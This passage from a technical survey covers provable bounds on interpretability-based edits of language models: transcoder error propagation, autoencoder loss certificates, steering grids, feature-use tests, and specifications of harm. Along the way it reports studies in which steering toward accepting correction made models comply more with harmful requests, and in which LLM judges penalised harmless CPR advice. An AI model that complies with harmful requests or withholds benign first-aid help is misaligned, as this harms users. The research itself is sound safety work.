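The first term on the right is at most $L_i\lVert\hat x_i-x_i\rVert$, because the same block acts on two different inputs. The second is at most $\varepsilon_i$, because two versions of the block act on the same input. Both models start from the same activation, so the difference is initially zero. Applying the inequality block by block gives the theorem.

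To compare effects, we apply the theorem once to the unmodified run and once to the modified run. We then multiply each result by the Lipschitz constant of the final step that turns activations into the chosen output, and add the two products.

The proof uses the replacement's error only at $x_i$, the activations of the original model. On the unmodified run, these are the kind of activations the transcoder was trained on. But the proof also needs a Lipschitz constant for the replacement block, and a transcoder with JumpReLU features doesn't have one, because its output jumps when a feature crosses its threshold. We can avoid this by adding and subtracting $B_i(\hat x_i)$ instead. The proof then uses the original block's Lipschitz constant instead of the replacement's, but it also needs the transcoder's error at $\hat x_i$, the activations of the replacement model, which are outside the transcoder's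 training data even without an intervention.

Suppose every block has a Lipschitz constant of 1.5. An error can then grow by a factor of up to $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300, over 20 later blocks. If each of 21 blocks adds an error of 0.01, the bound on the final error is about 100, compared with 0.21 if the constants were 1. The first five blocks account for 87 percent of the bound, so the early transcoders need to be the most accurate.

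The theorem also requires each replacement layer to be accurate by itself, without later layers correcting its errors. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), which uses transcoders to study how a reasoning model differs from its base model, tested this by replacing only the first few layers, the last few or a single one. The output divergence, measured on sampled text, fell steadily as more of the reasoning model's own layers remained. This suggests that each adapter approximates its own layer, but it doesn't establish a bound.

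A verifier can also bound the difference between the two networks directly, as ReluDiff and *SimCert* (2026) do for a network and its compressed copy. The small network's output then approximates the large one's to within a guaranteed error. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) computed a bound of 26.12 on this error in an example with random weights. ReluDiff pairs neurons across the two networks, which works for a compressed copy, but a transcoder's features usually don't match MLP neurons one-to-one, so a verifier would have to compare whole layers.

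### What BlockCert tested

Andric applied BlockCert to GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat and Llama-3.2-3B. For each block, the system produces a surrogate and a certificate. The certificate records the surrogate's largest error on a list of prompts and identifies the exact files used. Anyone can rerun the surrogate to check the recorded errors.

The surrogates have the same architecture and weights as the original blocks, so the only errors come from numerical differences between two implementations of the same calculation. The experiments therefore don't test a sparse replacement, whose errors would be much larger.

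The theorem is proved, but it also assumes error limits that hold for every input, and these have not been proved for real models. The limits used are the largest errors seen on a few prompts. For example, TinyLlama's ten "stress" prompts contain 251 tokens in total. Andric says clearly that the certificates are empirical and guarantee nothing about other prompts.

On the stress prompts, the largest errors in five selected TinyLlama blocks ranged from 0.002 to 0.041. A model made entirely of surrogates matched the original's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, to within 0.00006.

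The computed Lipschitz constants for those five blocks ranged from 160,000 to 600,000. If the other 17 blocks have similar constants, the theorem's bound for the full model is above $10^{100}$. In a test that combined several surrogates, the largest observed difference was 2.13.

Andric also tried multiplying the output of the MLP in block 15 by 0.33. On a small test set, TinyLlama then refused 3 of 12 harmful requests, up from 0, and its answers to harmless requests barely changed. The edit changed the block's output by up to 4.26 and the final activation by up to 42.23, a tenfold increase over the six later blocks, or a factor of about 1.5 per block. The measured growth on these prompts was close to the constant in the example above, while the constants available for a proof were more than 100,000 times as large.

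### A certificate for the average loss

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) avoid Lipschitz constants by bounding an average. They replace the activation at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, leave the later layers unchanged, and ask whether the resulting proxy model predicts text well enough to give a useful upper bound on the original model's loss.

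Their proxy uses only a pool of features that were active on a separate set of calibration text. The bound has three terms:

$$\text{Loss}(M)\le\text{Loss}(\text{proxy})+\epsilon+D\eta$$

- $\text{Loss}(\text{proxy})$ is the average loss of the proxy restricted to the pool.
- $\epsilon$ is the average absolute difference between the original model's loss and the loss of a proxy that can use every feature.
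- $\eta$ is the share of inputs that need a feature outside the pool, and $D$ is the largest possible difference between two losses.

The first two terms would be enough if the proxy could use every feature. The third is needed because the proxy can use only features in the pool. This restriction changes its output only on inputs where it would otherwise use a feature outside the pool, and on those inputs it changes the loss by at most $D$. To make $D$ finite, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average each prediction with the uniform distribution. They estimate all three terms on new text and add margins from Hoeffding's inequality.

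With 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, the bounds were well below the loss from uniform guessing, which they use as the threshold for a vacuous result. The losses are in bits per token:

| Model | Layer | Measured loss | Bound through the proxy | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 12 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 17.0 |

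Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the original Llama model gives a much tighter bound of 5.5 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this and use the looser bound to test how much predictive information the autoencoder preserves.

The bound is loose partly because it includes the reconstruction gap twice. The proxy's loss is usually higher than the original's by about $\epsilon$, and the formula then adds another $\epsilon$. For layer 30 of Llama, the original loss of 5.3 plus twice the gap of 0.9 gives 7.1, which is nearly the whole bound before the sampling margins are added.

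Results for Llama depended strongly on the layer. The third column below shows the lowest value the bound could reach with unlimited test data, if the measured terms stayed the same:

| Layer | Average loss gap | Lowest possible bound | Same most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 6.84 | 19.32 | 14.7% |
| 16 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36.2% |
| 24 | 2.61 | 10.72 | 46.6% |
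| 30 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67.0% |

Uniform guessing scores 16.97, so the bound is vacuous at layer 16 and at the earlier layers tested, however much text the researchers use. To find out why, they passed the original activation and its reconstruction through the next few blocks and compared the predictions after each one. Reconstructions in early layers started out less accurate and the differences grew quickly, while in late layers the differences started small and barely grew. The composition theorem includes both causes, as the size of an error and the factors that later multiply it.

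Some of the damage may come from the test itself, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only 64 features active at a time, while Llama's autoencoders were designed for 192. The bound varied little between layers in GPT-2 Small, so the pattern in Llama doesn't hold for every model.

The bound also depends on the amount of calibration text. Increasing it from 280,000 to 2.24 million tokens cut the share of Llama's test inputs that needed a feature outside the pool from 25 percent to 0.3 percent, and lowered the bound from 12.1 bits to 7.9. The bounds remained useful when the researchers replaced 15 percent of the test tokens at random, but were vacuous on completely random text.

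None of this certifies the effect of a single feature. The loss gap compares unmodified runs, so it is an average version of the first error in the transfer inequality. It doesn't measure the second error, and two models with the same loss can respond differently to an ablation. The gap is also large compared with many feature effects. In the experiments described earlier, ablating a feature for an ordinary noun lowered the noun's logit by about 0.06 on average. If no other logit changes, this raises the loss on that word by at most 0.09 bits, about a tenth of Llama's smallest gap.

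A researcher could estimate the second error by running both models with the ablation on sampled prompts. But comparing the original model's ablated and unmodified runs on those prompts already gives a direct estimate of the feature's average effect. For a fixed intervention, going through the replacement model therefore only loosens the bound.

### What to do with the error node

A proof about a replacement model has to specify what happens to each error node when the activations change. For the toy model with $h_2=0.5$, the three options give different answers:

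| Treatment of the error | Effect of the ablation | Model that the result covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze it at its recorded value | 2 | Local replacement model | The result may be false for the original |
| Allow any value in a proved range | Between 1 and 2 | Original model | The range makes the bound looser |
| Recompute it with the original MLP | 1 | Original model | The verifier must handle the full MLP |

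Freezing the error takes the least work because the error node is then a known constant. The resulting bound applies to the local replacement model for one prompt, and extending it to the original model requires a separate bound on the second error. The other two options cover the original model only if the proof also allows for changes in attention patterns and normalization denominators.

For the second option, the verifier must first prove a range for the error that also holds on modified activations. In the toy model, the transcoder omits the term $-2\,\text{ReLU}(h_1-h_2)$. As $h_1$ varies from 0 to 1 with $h_2=0.5$, this term lies between −1 and 0. The output after the ablation is therefore between −1 and 0. The output before the ablation was 1, so the effect is between 1 and 2.

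In a real model, the range could easily be larger than the effect. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for their 18-layer model has an error of 11.5 percent. If that figure is the squared error as a share of the MLP output's squared length, a typical error is about 34 percent as long as the output. A single feature's contribution is only about 10 percent as long, by the rough estimate used earlier for ordinary steering. The proof would have to allow for an unknown error, in any direction, more than three times as long as the contribution the researcher wants to ablate.

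A better approach is to bound how much the error can change. If the difference between the MLP and the transcoder has a Lipschitz constant $K$ over the relevant region, then a change of $\delta$ in their input can change the error by at most $K\lVert\delta\rVert$, so smaller interventions need a smaller allowance for error. Training the transcoder to match the MLP's slopes, as Olah suggested, could help make $K$ small. For JumpReLU features, the proof also has to split the region at every threshold that a feature might cross.

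Recomputing the error at the modified input $x$ means adding $\text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)$ to the transcoder's output, which cancels the transcoder and leaves the original MLP. This removes the replacement error but gives up the simpler structure that made the replacement attractive. A verifier should then leave the transcoder out of that layer, since bounding its two occurrences separately could lose the cancellation. A researcher could also keep the original MLPs in the early layers, where errors have the largest multipliers in the composition theorem, and use transcoders with bounded errors in later layers.

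According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), autoencoder errors need different treatment from transcoder errors because an autoencoder reconstructs a state, whereas a transcoder reconstructs a computation. The ablation formula in the background section leaves the autoencoder's error in place, and the original model's later layers run on the result, so there is no replacement error to carry over.

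*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) instead discards the error in both runs, as Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis does. Both runs therefore use the replacement model, and the original model may respond differently.

The transfer problem also disappears if people use the replacement model itself. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, replace the MLP at the steering layer with a transcoder and don't add its error back. They train the transcoder while steering it, so its training data include modified activations. The training rewards the intended behaviour under steering. It also rewards matching the original model's outputs, both on harmful requests under steering and on all the training text without steering.

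The steering was meant to make models more willing to accept correction, but it also made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. On requests from datasets not used in training, replacing the MLP with a transcoder reduced the compliance rate under one steering method from 42 to 14 percent in Gemma-3-4B and from 35 to 13 percent in Gemma-3-12B. Yu and colleagues measured these rates but don't prove a bound. A bound proved for the modified model wouldn't need to be carried over to the original, but the proof would still have to bound the original attention and MLP layers that follow the transcoder.

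## A guarantee about a direction is not a guarantee about its label

A feature's label is a short description that a person or a language model writes after reading texts on which the feature fires. The bounds in the previous sections use the feature's vectors but not its label, so every proof about the Polish-surnames feature would still be valid if someone relabeled it "bananas".

Someone who reads "ablating the Polish-surnames feature changes this logit by at most 2" may still think that the proof has established something about Polish surnames. It helps to separate three claims:

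- A direction claim is that adding a certain vector changes a certain logit by at most a stated amount. Proving it takes the weights and a set of inputs.
- A use claim is that the model itself relies on the feature to produce a behaviour. Testing it takes a comparison with the values that the feature has when nobody intervenes.
- A label claim is that the feature represents the concept its label names. Testing it takes a definition of the concept that somebody can check.

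### A true bound with a false label

A feature that fires on the word "wait" might have the label "reconsidering an argument". A certificate could correctly show that steering with the feature raises the logit of "wait" by between 1 and 2 on every input in some set, even though the label is wrong. The feature also fires on "please wait for the bus", and it doesn't fire when the model corrects itself with "on second thoughts".

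Ma, Liang and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, 2026) use a "wait" detector as an example of this problem. By their definition, a genuine reasoning feature must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, must not fire on non-reasoning text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and must keep firing on paraphrases of the reasoning.

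They tested these conditions in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from other text, and inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into text without reasoning. This activated between 45 and 90 percent of the features. For the rest, a language model wrote counterexamples, either non-reasoning texts that activated the feature or paraphrased reasoning that didn't. No feature met all three conditions.

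Ma and colleagues also give a reason to expect this. Suppose reasoning text has one fixed cue, such as "wait", plus a part of size $b$ that varies randomly over $n$ dimensions. A sparsity penalty $\lambda$ sets every coefficient smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. The cue sits in one large coefficient and survives, while the varying part spreads over many small ones. In their simplified model, the share of the varying part's squared size that survives is at most

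$$\frac{2\,\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. With $\lambda=0.4b$, this is 5.4 percent for 100 dimensions and less than 0.01 percent for 400. The conditions are strict, though, and a model could represent reasoning across many features even if no single one passes.

There is a weak guarantee for labels. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that, with a finite list of candidate concepts and independently sampled test data, the concept that best matches a neuron on the data is close to the best match on the list. If the list contains "reasoning" but not "the word wait", the method could still label the imaginary feature above "reasoning". The guarantee also covers only how well the concept matches the neuron's activations, not what happens when someone steers.

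### Steering grids

Researchers usually label a feature from the texts that activate it most, then steer with it at one typical strength to see whether the output fits the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this test fills in one cell of a larger grid. Its columns are steering strengths, and its rows are steering with one feature, several features together, and a random direction of comparable size.

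Their clearest case is a feature in Gemma-2-2B. From its top texts, they labelled it as a disclaimer about being an AI, combined with comparisons to humans. They then asked the model three introspective questions, such as what question fascinates it, and collected 36 answers at each strength:

| Steering strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers in a collective "we" voice |
|---|---|---|
| −200 | 61.1% | 100% |
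| −100 | 77.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% |
| +200 | 97.2% | 0% |

Subtracting the direction made disclaimers rarer, as the label suggests, but it also made the model speak as "we", which the label gives no reason to expect. The steered answers at −200 had almost as varied a vocabulary as ordinary ones, so the model hadn't simply broken down. At that strength every answer used the "we" voice and 61 percent still contained a disclaimer, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the voice as replacing the disclaimer. A certificate for the logits of disclaimer phrases could be correct at all these strengths and still not cover the change in voice.

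A disclaimer feature in Qwen3-1.7B gives weaker evidence. Adding its direction at a strength of 500 reduced disclaimers from 87.5 to 34.4 percent of 96 answers, and the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher. But only 12 of the 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and had a normally varied vocabulary. The usual detector for broken text, which looks for looping words, flagged none of the 96.

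The label also depended on which texts the labellers read. Two language models that labelled this feature from its top unsteered texts both chose introspection, not disclaimers. Two others read steered texts, and both gave the label "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic".

One steering experiment used three Qwen features labelled as philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre largely intact. Subtracting all three produced recipes with invented codes in place of ingredients. A strict detector found such codes in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations equally, and none of 360 for five other sets of three features. The labels give no reason to expect these features to affect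 a recipe for tomato soup. Certifying each ablation separately wouldn't reveal the effect either, because none of the three certificates would cover the joint edit.

We don't know how common such cases are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features and found no further clean switch, but steering strong enough to change Qwen's style usually damages its text, so the screen had little chance of finding one. They also made their labels from the models' own answers to a few dozen prompts, and a label based on a large body of text might have included the second behaviour.

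### Does the model use the feature?

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* found that a feature's effects vary between contexts. It also warns that evidence about when a feature activates doesn't, on its own, establish that the feature contributes to the output. Steering shows that the feature can contribute, but often at activations that never occur naturally.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined a feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires on names the model doesn't know. Earlier researchers had found that steering with it makes the model decline to answer. Che and Li confirmed this on 400 questions, where steering raised the share the model declined from 33 to 79 percent. But steering pushed the feature's activation to about 118, while its highest natural value on a similar set of questions was 31.7. Setting the feature at a single token to 15.5,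 near the top of its ordinary range, raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting it to 118 at the same token raised the share by 12 points.

To measure use, they swap natural values between matched prompts. Let $x_+$ be a prompt that tends to produce the behaviour and $x_-$ one that doesn't, with feature values $z_+$ and $z_-$. Write $s(x,z)$ for the strength of the behaviour on prompt $x$ with the feature set to $z$, and $N$ for the average natural difference between the two kinds of prompt. Then

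$$\text{installation}=\frac1N\,\operatorname{mean}\bigl(s(x_-,z_+)-s(x_-,z_-)\bigr)$$

$$\text{removal}=\frac1N\,\operatorname{mean}\bigl(s(x_+,z_+)-s(x_+,z_-)\bigr)$$

Installation measures whether the feature's natural value is enough to produce the behaviour, and removal measures whether the behaviour depends on the feature. The two results can differ a lot. If either of two features is enough to make the model decline, installing one gives 1 and removing one gives 0. If the model needs both to decline, installing one gives 0 and removing one gives 1.

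A third test, called rescue, changes the model at an earlier layer, restores the feature to its natural value and measures how much of the behaviour returns. Che and Li take the larger of the removal and rescue results as the strength of use.

| Tested component | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 features for subject-verb agreement, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Direction separating known from unknown names, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
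| Direction separating known from unknown names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| Known-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |

A set of dictionary features can pass, as the agreement features do. The two single features transfer little of the natural difference, and all four of their intervals include zero. With only 148 prompt pairs, those intervals don't rule out a modest role. Low removal scores may also understate how much a model uses a feature, because later parts of the model can compensate for its removal.

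A certificate that steering at full strength makes the model decline could therefore be correct even if the model never uses the feature this way. A certificate of use would have to bound the effect of swapping in natural values and compare it with the natural difference. Both are averages over prompt pairs, so the confidence bounds described earlier could cover them. The certificate would also have to specify how the researcher writes the new values into the model. When Che and Li wrote the agreement features' values with a method that matched the requested activations more closely, installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56.

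### Features that match a concept but never fire

Some features have the right direction for a concept but don't respond to it. For example, a model might store two concepts on one axis, writing $+1$ for concept A and $-1$ for concept B. Suppose a dictionary learns one feature for this axis, with direction $+1$ and activation $\text{ReLU}(h)$. When B is present, $h=-1$, so the activation is 0.

Researchers often match features to concepts by the cosine between their directions, ignoring the sign. By that measure the feature matches B perfectly, although it points in the opposite direction. Subtracting its direction from the stream produces B, so the feature is good for steering B even though it can't detect it. On inputs that contain only B, we can prove that ablating the feature changes nothing, and anyone who trusts the label might mistake this for proof that the model doesn't use B.

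Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found such pairs in a small artificial network that represents 32 concepts in 8 dimensions, 22 of them well. Bal trained a good dictionary and a deliberately poor one, each with 128 features. For each of the 22 concepts, Bal found the best-matching feature and presented 500 inputs containing only that concept. A feature that never fired was called causally inert.

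In the first run, 17 of the 22 best matches in the poor dictionary were inert, compared with 2 in the good one. The abstract describes the 17 as having passed the usual threshold, a cosine of at least 0.90. Few of them can have passed it, since the poor dictionary reached that threshold for only about 11 percent of the concepts. A second run with reproducible training is easier to interpret. The poor dictionary matched 18 concepts at 0.90 or better, and 3 of those features were inert. The good one matched all 22, and 2 were inert, with cosines above 0.999. All five inert features belonged to opposite pairs like A and B. Steering with them in the right direction moved the intended output 143 to 310 times as much as the other outputs.

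The network is tiny, and the second run trained each dictionary only once, so these rates don't carry over to language models. Bal also tested a published dictionary for GPT-2 small against 83 hand-written concepts. Only 7 had a matching feature, even at a lower threshold of 0.5, and 1 of those 7 matches was inert. One feature was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

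### Definitions that a program can check

Uddin and colleagues prove that an edit removes a skill, which requires a rule for when the skill is present. One of their rules is that the input contains more opening than closing quotation marks. A program can count the marks, so every input has a right answer to compare with the model's. They call such a rule decidable and say that real harmful capabilities don't have one.

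"Harmful advice" has no such rule. Instructions for picking a lock may help a burglar or someone locked out of their own house, and reasonable people disagree about where to draw the line. Nobody can write a list of all the harmful responses of a given length, or get everyone to agree on one. The property is still computable in the strict sense, because there are finitely many such responses and a program could in principle look up each one in the list.

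Image recognition has the same problem. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that if we could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog, we probably wouldn't need the network. Researchers therefore use substitutes for the missing definition, and each substitute changes what the guarantee covers.

### A classifier

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposed including a second network in the proof, called a specification network, that detects whether the concept is present. The proof then gives an exact guarantee about the two networks together, such as "for every input in this set, the specification network's harm score stays below 0.5". The guarantee does not cover harm that the specification network misses.

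A classifier can also penalize the wrong answers. *SpecEval* (2025) used language models to judge whether other models followed OpenAI's published rules. One rule is to avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if followed improperly. The judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR prevents that kind of harm. An edit certified against these judges might make a model withhold first-aid instructions.

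For large models, researchers can sample responses and bound how often the classifier flags them. One specification in *Lumos* (2025), a system for certifying language models, requires 1,000 three-turn conversations, an external judge that labels each response safe or unsafe, and an exact binomial bound with 95 percent confidence. That bound accounts for sampling error but not for the judge's mistakes, which can matter more. Che and Li scored the same 400 steered responses in two ways. A phrase-matching rule counted 92 percent as refusals, while a language-model judge counted 79 percent. Hoeffding's margin for 400 samples is about 7 points, roughly half the difference between the two methods.

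*Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) objects that a judge is itself a black box, so we can't verify that it identifies harm correctly. We can at least estimate how much it misses:

$$P(\text{harmful}) \le P(\text{flagged}) + P(\text{harmful and not flagged})$$

If the judge flags none of 1,000 random responses, the first term is at most 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. If people then read 1,000 random unflagged responses and find no harm, the second term is also at most 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. Either bound could fail, so the total is at most 0.6 percent with at least 90 percent confidence. The responses must come from the edited model, since the edit may have changed the kinds of mistakes the judge makes.

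### A human panel or a list of cases

In that calculation, "harmful" means what the readers consider harmful. A panel's judgment is closer to what most people mean by harm than a classifier's is, but a panel can read only a sample, so it can't support a claim about every input in a region. Its members also disagree. The two people who labelled responses for Che and Li, using six categories, agreed on 89 percent of them. A guarantee based on a panel should therefore state who was on it, what instructions they had and how they settled disagreements.

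Exact proofs are possible again with a finite list of forbidden words, or of prompts with their correct answers, like the 1,280 quotation-mark prompts described earlier. A program can check every item, so there is no sampling error. But the guarantee covers only the items on the list, and a model can give dangerous instructions without using any forbidden word. Lists work best for narrow skills, such as producing a particular password.

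### What a bound is worth without a label

Suppose a company plans to switch off feature 11,898 and wants to know whether the model will still do arithmetic. If a certificate shows that switching it off lowers the right answer's margin by at most 0.5 on a set of arithmetic prompts, the model will still answer correctly on every prompt in the set where the margin was above 0.5. This guarantee holds whether the feature's label is right, wrong or missing, and it concerns arithmetic, which has a checkable definition.

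A cap on side effects can limit how much more likely an edit makes harmful responses, without requiring a definition of harm. Suppose that after a given prompt and any partial response, the edit changes the probability of any set of next tokens by at most $\varepsilon$. Over a response of $T$ tokens, the probability of any set of responses can then change by at most $T\varepsilon$. The harmful responses are one such set, however harm is defined. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and 200 tokens, the edit can't make harmful responses more than 2 percentage points more likely on that prompt.

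The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is tiny. If every logit can move by up to $c$, the best general bound on $\varepsilon$ is about $c/2$, so the example requires logits to move by no more than 0.0002. If they can move by 0.01, the bound after 200 tokens is already 100 percent, which is vacuous. The bound is somewhat tighter for sparse features, because tokens before a feature's first activation add nothing to the total. The method also can't show that an edit has removed a harmful behaviour, because that requires a large change in a particular set of responses, which someone has to specify.

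A direction can also help in a proof when nobody is sure what it represents. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute lower bounds on the probability that a model gives a harmful response to one prompt. They get a direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless responses, then steer along it to find harmful responses that the model would rarely produce by itself. They then add up the probabilities of these responses in the unsteered model. If the search finds three different responses with probabilities of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01 percent, the probability of a harmful response is at least 0.08 percent.

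The sum is a sound lower bound even if the direction has nothing to do with harm, because a poor direction only makes the search find less. But how meaningful the bound is depends on how responses are classed as harmful. Nazeri and colleagues allow this to be done with a list of forbidden words, a classifier or human moderators.
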